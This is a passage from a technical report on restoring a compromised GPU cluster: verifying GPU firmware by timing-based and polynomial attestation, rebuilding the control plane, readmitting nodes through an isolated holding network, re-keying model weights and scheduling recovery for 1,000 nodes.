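That impressive margin comes from a version without the self-modifying code. With that code, the GPU often sat waiting for instructions and reached only 75% of its peak speed, leaving spare capacity that an attacker could use. The team restored full speed by adding an inner loop, but the verifier's own calculation then took 2,337 seconds (39 minutes) on the Intel CPU. They considered this too slow to be practical, so SAGE has no usable version that combines its tightest timing with its full defence.

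The paper also gives a probability of 0.082 that a particular memory location never enters the checksum, and calls this negligible. An 8% chance is not negligible, and the formula as printed gives about 15%. The true risk is probably far smaller, because the formula leaves out the design's thousands of threads, which each read memory separately.

Once the check has passed, the job runs at its normal speed. The check itself took about 760 million clock cycles, 3.5 times as long as a large matrix multiplication and about 15,000 times as long as a small one. In the fast version, the verifier also needed 102 seconds on the Intel CPU to compute the expected answer. At that rate, checking eight GPUs one after another would take almost 14 minutes, which is reasonable after an intrusion but not before every short job.

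SAGE's assumptions are a bigger obstacle than its overhead. *SAGE* assumes that the GPU's driver and runtime software can be trusted while the rest of the host is hostile. On the eight-GPU server, the intruder could have replaced both, so the operator would first have to reinstall the host from a clean source. SAGE needs no secret in the GPU, but its verifier relies on an SGX enclave, which depends on a hardware root of trust in the CPU. Physical attacks have extracted SGX keys from the generation of Xeon processors used in the experiment.

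The verifier must also know the GPU's exact clock speed. If the GPU ran 1% faster than the verifier expected, the tampered program would finish in about 0.493 seconds and pass. The GPU's management firmware helps control the clock, and SAGE's tests did not include altered firmware.

Another GPU could also answer in place of the suspect one. The literature review *Remote Attestation* (2021) reports that timing-based methods normally assume that there is no such helper, that the verifier is nearby, and that nobody can speed up the program or run it in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues argue that network delay would expose a remote helper if the verifier's time limit is tight enough. But their limit left 2.3 milliseconds to spare, while messages inside a data centre can travel in microseconds. A newer, faster GPU nearby could save more time than the messages take.

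One proposal for checking several GPUs in one server is to start with the fastest and keep each checked GPU under the verifier's control while checking the next. With eight identical GPUs, another could answer in place of the first during its check, but by the eighth check the verifier would control the other seven, so none could help. The operator would also have to disconnect the server from other machines.

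### An unconditional root of trust, in theory

SAGE's designers tried to make their program the fastest possible, but they did not prove that nobody could write a faster one. In 2019, Gligor and Woo published a method that includes such a proof. They call it unconditional because it does not depend on a secret in the device, a trusted security chip, or a limit on the attacker's computing power.

The method treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. In a simplified form, the verifier sends a random number x, and the device evaluates:

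P(x) = v₀ + v₁x + v₂x² + … + v_d x^d (mod p)

Here the v values are the contents of memory, and p is a prime. The quickest way to evaluate the polynomial is Horner's rule, which starts with the last coefficient and repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the next one. Suppose memory holds 4, 1 and 3, with x = 5 and p = 11. The steps are 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, which leaves 5 after division by 11, then 5 × 5 + 4 = 29, which leaves 7. If malware has changed the middle word to 2, the result is 1 instead of 7.

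Two different memory contents can give the same answer for at most d values of x. An 80 GB memory has 10 billion eight-byte words, so with a prime near 2⁶⁴ the chance of a match is about one in two billion. The hash alone does not stop malware that keeps a clean copy of the words it has changed. To stop such malware, Gligor and Woo add more random values to the polynomial and prove that no program can compute the answer with less memory or in less time than the honest program. Malware that takes up memory or adds steps will therefore almost certainly produce a wrong or late answer.

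The proof applies to an abstract computer in which every instruction takes one unit of time. On an A100, reading a register takes no extra time, but reading main memory takes roughly 250 to 500 cycles, and thousands of threads run at once and compete for that memory. To carry the proof over to a GPU, someone would have to model all of this and then prove again that no faster program exists.

That would require complete specifications of the GPU and of every other processor in the server that could interfere, including the BMC and the network cards. NVIDIA does not publish enough about its GPUs' machine code for this, and the SAGE team had to work out much of it from examples. The method also needs a trusted verifier connected directly to the machine and a source of truly random numbers. Ivanov and colleagues add that the polynomials become very large for large memories and take on the order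 of minutes to compute.

*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) pursues the same aim on embedded hardware. The paper argues that flaws in security hardware are extremely hard to repair, which is a good reason to continue this research. But an embedded device has far less memory and far fewer processors than a GPU server, so success there would not show that the method works on an H100.

### What an operator can do now

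SAGE worked in part on a single A100, a GPU from 2020. There appears to be no published demonstration of SAGE or of Gligor and Woo's method on an H100 or Blackwell GPU, or across a cluster. For now, an operator could use a timing test to look for unexpected differences between GPUs, but passing the test would not justify returning model weights to a suspect GPU.

Timing may be more useful for recognizing individual chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences in a GPU's memory system to identify a consumer Blackwell card without a vendor key. If this works on data-centre models, an operator could record each GPU's timing pattern before an incident and compare it afterwards. A match would suggest the same chip is still there, even if someone has stolen its key, but it would not show what code the chip is running.

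For the eight-GPU server, the operator should first look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect part, NVIDIA's security processor. Access logs and cameras can help rule out a physical attack. A direct copy of the flash and, on boards that have one, the external root of trust give evidence about the firmware.

If the doubt remains and the model weights are valuable, the operator should replace the GPU. A new GPU solves the problem of a stolen device key because it has a different secret. If the problem is a ROM flaw shared by every GPU of that model, replacement helps only if the operator has also closed the intruder's route to the flaw or has bought a model with a corrected ROM.

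## Rebuilding the cluster configuration and readmitting machines

An intruder who controlled the eight-GPU server's host could read its credentials for the cluster's control plane. The intruder could use them to add a scheduling rule that runs a container named "metrics-agent" with administrator rights on every machine that joins the cluster. If the operator then restored the firmware, reinstalled the host and checked the GPUs, the server would pass every test but start the intruder's container within a minute of rejoining.

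The server's measurements were correct, but they covered only what it loaded at start-up, and the rule was in a database on another machine. An unaltered scheduler will carry out a malicious rule as reliably as a legitimate one. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes the general limit of remote attestation, which certifies which program a distant machine runs but not whether that program obeys a policy.

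### Settings that hardware measurements miss

Even on a single machine, attestation can miss settings that the system reads after measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes Meta's service for processing private messages in confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Before the launch, the auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the virtual machine read a file of environment variables after measurement, so a malicious insider could have used a variable to load extra code without invalidating the attestation report. In another, the hypervisor could supply false tables describing the machine's hardware that gave a fake device access to protected memory.

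Meta fixed the first flaw by strictly limiting what the variables may contain, and the second by using a bootloader that verifies the tables. An operator has the same two choices for any setting on a node and can either measure it or treat it as if an attacker had written it.

A read-only verified disk covers the most files at once. With dm-verity, the Linux feature described earlier, a single hash represents the whole disk. If the measured start-up includes that hash, changing any file on the disk changes the measurement. This method suits a system image that changes only with each release, but it cannot protect files that the node must write.

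For other files, the operator can use Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), in which the kernel hashes files as the system runs or reads them and extends a TPM register with each hash. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) tested IMA during a compile of the Linux kernel, which opens many files. Measuring every program and every file that the administrator account read caused no noticeable slowdown. When the researchers ran an unapproved script, the verifier detected it in under a second. Like start-up measurements, IMA does not detect later changes in memory.

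Each node must check a container image's signature before starting it. The configuration should also identify each image by its hash, because a name such as "latest" can later refer to a different image. Confidential containers add a check for each pod, a group of containers that run together. According to Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on bare metal*, one agent inside the pod's virtual machine sends evidence for attestation, another manages secrets, and a third enforces rules about what may run. The settings for these agents arrive with the pod's description, so the verifier must check them too.

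The operator exports the remaining settings from the running cluster and compares them with a protected record. This record is a reviewed copy of the settings, stored with its history on a system the intruder could not write to.

| Setting | What an intruder could leave behind | How the operator can deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the node's system image | An altered program or start-up script | Measure them with a verified disk or IMA |
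| Container images | Altered code under a familiar name | Check the signature and hash on each node |
| Scheduler rules | A job that runs on every new node | Compare with the protected record |
| Access roles | A spare administrator account | Compare with the protected record |
| Network partitions | A route from suspect machines to clean ones | Compare, then try to connect across them |
| Stored secrets | Nothing, since a copy is enough | Replace them |

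A comparison can only reveal differences from the recorded configuration. Many clusters have accounts that an engineer created by hand or switch settings that nobody recorded, and these will look just like an intruder's changes. The operator should remove any that no one can explain and see whether anything legitimate stops working.

### The order of work

Each part of the cluster decides what the next part may do, so a mistake early in the rebuild spreads to everything after it. The work should go in this order:

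1. Build the verifier and create new signing keys on machines outside the incident.
2. Rebuild the control plane from reviewed configuration.
3. Readmit a small group of nodes and run test jobs on them.
4. Readmit the rest.

If the old verifier ran in the affected cluster, the operator cannot use it to clear that cluster. An intruder who controlled it could have added the hash of altered firmware to its approved list, or made it pass a particular machine. A second verifier in the same cluster would have the same problem. The operator has to start from something a person can check without the cluster, such as the clean computer and images prepared during containment.

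The old verifier's verdicts can't be trusted from the date of the first intrusion onwards. The raw reports behind them may still be useful because the devices signed them, and the new verifier can recheck those signatures. However, it can't confirm that the old nonces were fresh.

The operator needs new signing keys even if nobody stole the old ones. If the intruder altered a build server, that server may have compiled malicious code into images and given them valid signatures. Perry and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes a common software library on a build system. The team then has to identify every program built during the period at risk and everywhere it was installed. The operator should rebuild those programs on a clean machine, sign them with the new key, and remove the old public key from the node images so that the old signatures stop working.

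The operator should rebuild the control plane from the configuration as it stood before the first intrusion and review each later change before adding it back. Restoring the control plane's database from a recent backup would also restore the "metrics-agent" rule.

Responders' emergency changes can get lost at this stage. Perry and colleagues describe a team that blocks an attacker by adding a rule directly to a router, without recording it, so that the attacker gets no warning. An automatic update from the official configuration would delete the rule. They advise turning off automatic updates until the rule is in the official configuration, and setting a reminder to turn them back on.

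The nodes rejoin the cluster last because a clean node that joins a compromised control plane becomes suspect again. Nodes that have passed their checks should not share a network with nodes still waiting to be checked.

### The holding network in Bolted

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built a system called Bolted for customers who rent whole servers and do not want to trust the previous tenant or, as far as possible, the cloud provider. Recovering a cluster poses much the same problem, since the operator has to admit machines that someone hostile may have used. Bolted puts each server through the following steps:

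1. An isolation service changes the network switches so that the server can reach only the provisioning and attestation services. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues call this holding network an airlock. Servers in it cannot reach each other, so an infected one cannot spread anything.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot, a small open-source replacement for most of UEFI, and an attestation agent. LinuxBoot wipes the server's memory.
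3. The agent sends measurements signed by the server's TPM to the verifier, Keylime. The provider publishes each TPM's public key in advance, so another server cannot answer in its place.
4. If the measurements match, Keylime sends the server an operating system kernel and the keys to its encrypted disk and network, and the isolation service connects it to the customer's network.
5. If they do not match, the isolation service moves the server to a pool of rejected machines, cut off from the rest.

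Anyone can compile LinuxBoot from its source and get an identical file, so customers can compute its expected hash themselves. The disk is on the network, so there is no local disk to clean.

| Setup | Time to bring one server into use |
|---|---|
| Bolted with LinuxBoot in flash, no attestation | Under 3 minutes |
| Bolted with LinuxBoot in flash, attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| Bolted with ordinary UEFI, attestation, encrypted disk and network | About 7 minutes |
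| Foreman, a common installation tool, with no security checks | About 11 minutes |

Bolted took seven minutes and was 1.6 times as fast as Foreman, which implies about 11 minutes for Foreman. Attestation added only about 25%. The choice of firmware mattered more, since start-up checks took 40 seconds with LinuxBoot and about four minutes with UEFI.

These times come from one Dell server without GPUs. In a separate test with up to 16 servers, the time stayed roughly constant up to eight servers and then rose sharply. The prototype had only one airlock, so servers went through attestation one at a time. Those 16 servers had no TPM chips, and the researchers simulated the delay a real chip would add.

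Bolted did not check GPU or BMC firmware because in 2019 there was no standard way for such parts to report to an outside party. An operator can now add the GPUs' signed reports to the third step, but the BMC still has to be clean beforehand. The isolation service matters just as much, because anyone who can change the switches can let a server out of the airlock. The operator should therefore replace the switches' passwords before admitting the first node.

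Encrypting traffic between nodes protects it from a compromised switch but slows communication. In Bolted's tests, encryption roughly halved the network's speed even with hardware support, and one communication-heavy scientific program took about three times as long. Training a large model also involves constant communication, so a training cluster may have to rely on carefully checked switches instead.

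### Releasing credentials and model-weight keys

The last thing a node needs is access to secrets, including the key that decrypts the model weights. A key service should release this key only against a fresh attestation report. For a node with a confidential virtual machine, the exchange can work like this:

1. The key service sends a new nonce.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and asks the CPU to sign a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the new public key. It also collects GPU reports with the same nonce.
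3. The verifier checks the reports, the device IDs and the versions.
4. The key service encrypts the weights key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
5. The node's other credentials expire after a set time, such as an hour, and the node has to send new reports to renew them.

Because the CPU's report contains a hash of the public key, an intruder cannot forward a genuine report and substitute their own key. The nonce prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. The audit of WhatsApp's service found that its reports originally contained no fresh value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one machine once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from each connection in the report.

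The auditors found two more errors that a key service could repeat. The software read AMD's firmware patch level from the report instead of AMD's signed certificate, so compromised firmware could falsify it. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the service also accepted reports from any genuine AMD processor, whether or not Meta owned it, so one compromised processor anywhere would have been enough for an attack.

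None of this protects the weights while the old credentials still work, because an intruder with a copied storage password can download them without sending any report. The operator should have revoked the credentials known to be exposed during containment, but also has to replace every other credential that the suspect machines could read before the key service issues new ones. Perry and colleagues recommend starting with administrators' credentials, accounts known to be compromised, and accounts that can reach sensitive resources. They also warn that an attacker who has cracked several old passwords may guess the next ones, so new passwords should be random.

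If the intruder could have read the key that encrypts the model weights, the operator should re-encrypt the weights with a new key, because replacing the storage system's password does not change the encryption of the files in it. Re-encryption protects the stored copy but not any copy the intruder has already taken.

A vendor's blog post, *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure*, argues that none of this replacement would be necessary if each credential stayed inside a DPU that signs requests but never reveals its keys. Although an intruder couldn't copy the keys, one who controls the host could still have the DPU sign requests, including some that could create ordinary credentials that work elsewhere. The operator would therefore still have to review what the host did during the intrusion.

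The same system can withdraw access later. In Bolted, when the verifier detected the unapproved script, it signaled the other servers to stop accepting the affected server's network key. They cut that server off about three seconds after the violation. Few human responders could act that quickly, though an intruder, particularly an automated one, can still do a lot in three seconds.

### Inference servers that keep nothing

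Servers that only run a finished model do not need to keep data between requests, which makes them easier to restore. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, to work this way. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, each node's security processor generates a new random key for the data volume at every reboot and never stores it. After a restart, nobody can read what was on the volume, including anything an intruder left there.

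An operator can get a similar effect on Linux by encrypting scratch disks with a key that exists only in memory. Investigators then have to copy the disk before the server restarts. Training servers can use this method only for temporary files, because their checkpoints have to survive a restart.

Apple also publishes the measurements of every PCC release in an append-only log, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only for nodes whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Because the device makes this check, an intruder who controls the load balancer cannot bypass it. If an operator using this design mistakenly returned an unapproved node to service, the node could not read any requests it received. Only a few nodes can read each request, which also limits what one compromised node can see.

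Outsiders can verify only part of Apple's guarantees for Private Cloud Compute. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that the guarantees are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers cannot rebuild Apple's programs from source and compare the results. It also reports that the live service skipped a signature check on one kind of access token, although Apple's published source code includes the check. That flaw does not affect the nodes' attestation, but it is a reason to test the running system as well as read its code.

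According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, a researcher working in Apple's test environment found that PCC's attestation did not cover configuration files on the writable volume, so an altered node could look the same as a clean one. Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) mentions a fix to how the software handles file paths, but not whether attestation now covers those files.

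In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Both measures would help an operator who doubts one vendor's chip. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections that summer.

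### Checking the GPUs as a group

A job that uses all eight GPUs depends on the links between them as well as on each chip. Hopper does not encrypt traffic on those links, so a compromised switch could read or change it. NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation describes separate reports from the NVLink switches in Protected PCIe mode. An eight-GPU H100 server has four of these switches, so a full check needs 12 reports, one from each GPU and switch. On rack-scale systems, the external switch trays can also provide reports through SPDM and a TPM (NVIDIA, 2026).

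The required versions have risen. NVIDIA's notes for driver 580 list GPU board firmware 1.8.0, which is newer than the minimum Gu and colleagues gave, and version 1.5.0 or later of the tool that checks the group. The operator should choose one supported combination of versions before updating a thousand machines.

On Blackwell, NVLink encryption also depends on the driver version. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* found that the links did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. The setup worked only after driver 590 came out. An operator who restores an older driver could lose this protection.

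Intel's service returns one overall result for up to eight GPUs, and details for each. The overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, so a server could leave out a doubtful GPU and still pass. The operator's rule should require eight results, one for each expected device ID. The operator should also compare the switches' routing tables with the planned layout, and test the network partitions between servers by trying connections that should fail.

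### A schedule for 1,000 nodes

Suppose the whole cluster is suspect and has 1,000 nodes with eight GPUs each. No published account of a recovery gives times for a cluster like this, so the numbers below are assumptions, except those from Bolted.

- Restoring one node's firmware, including the mains power cut, takes 3 hours, and technicians can work on 50 nodes at once.
- Each node then spends 30 minutes in the holding network. This is much longer than Bolted's seven minutes because GPU servers have more parts to start and check.
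- The holding network has room for 10 nodes at a time, each isolated from the others, and so handles 20 nodes an hour.
- In 2% of nodes, the firmware update fails and technicians have to repeat it.
- Each GPU has a 0.5% chance of a harmless measurement mismatch, the same rate as in the earlier example.

The chance that at least one of a node's eight GPUs has a mismatch is:

1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 3.9%

The operator should therefore expect about 39 nodes with a mismatch and 20 with a failed update, or 59 in all after allowing for overlap.

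| Stage | Calculation | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier and signing keys | Assumed | 12 | 12 |
| Control plane | Assumed | 24 | 36 |
| First 50 nodes | 3 for firmware + 2.5 in the holding network + 24 of test jobs | 29.5 | 65.5 |
| Other 950 nodes | 19 batches × 3, + 2.5 for the last batch to clear the holding network | 59.5 | 125 |
| Second attempt on 20 failed updates | 3 + 1 | 4 | 129 |

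The rebuild takes just under five and a half days. Staff investigate the 39 mismatches while other nodes go through the rebuild. If they can explain three-quarters of the mismatches, about ten nodes stay out of service and 990 return.

A larger first group is more likely to expose a fault. If a fault affects 5% of nodes, a group of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one affected node (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a group of 50 has a 92% chance. The group should also include every hardware model in the cluster, so that a missing reference value for one model of network card stops a few nodes on the second day rather than several hundred later in the week.

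Adding enough technicians to restore 100 nodes at once would shorten the fourth stage by only nine hours, to 50.5, because the holding network would become the bottleneck. With a single airlock, as in Bolted's prototype, the holding network alone would take 500 hours, or about three weeks.

The verifier also depends on outside services. Intel warns that NVIDIA's service may throttle requests made without an access key, and that a nonce can expire during a long delay. Readmitting twenty nodes an hour should cause neither problem, but a thousand nodes restarting together after a power failure might. The operator should set up the key in advance and let nodes retry with a new nonce.

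### Evidence that the cluster is restored

Whoever declares the cluster restored should have a record of each of the following, kept on a system the intruder never reached. The test in which the cluster refuses a node follows Trail of Bits' advice to check how a system behaves when one of its parts misbehaves.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No machine is missing from the count | An inventory that lists every node, switch and spare part as readmitted, quarantined or scrapped |
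| The verifier is independent of the incident | A record of where its hardware and software came from, and the date of its new keys |
| The control plane contains only approved settings | An export that matches the reviewed configuration, with a named person for every difference |
| The cluster runs only approved images | A list of running image hashes, all signed with the new key |
| The firmware is current | The version of each component and how someone checked it, with a separate list of parts that nobody could check |
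| The nodes passed attestation | Saved reports with fresh nonces for every host, GPU and NVLink switch, matching the inventory |
| Old credentials no longer work | Logs of failed attempts to use them |
| Network partitions hold | Logs of blocked connections between partitions |
| The checks can fail | A deliberately altered test node that the verifier rejected and the key service refused |
| The way in is closed | A failed attempt to repeat the original attack on a test machine |
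| Temporary measures are under control | A list of emergency rules and exceptions, each with an owner and an end date |
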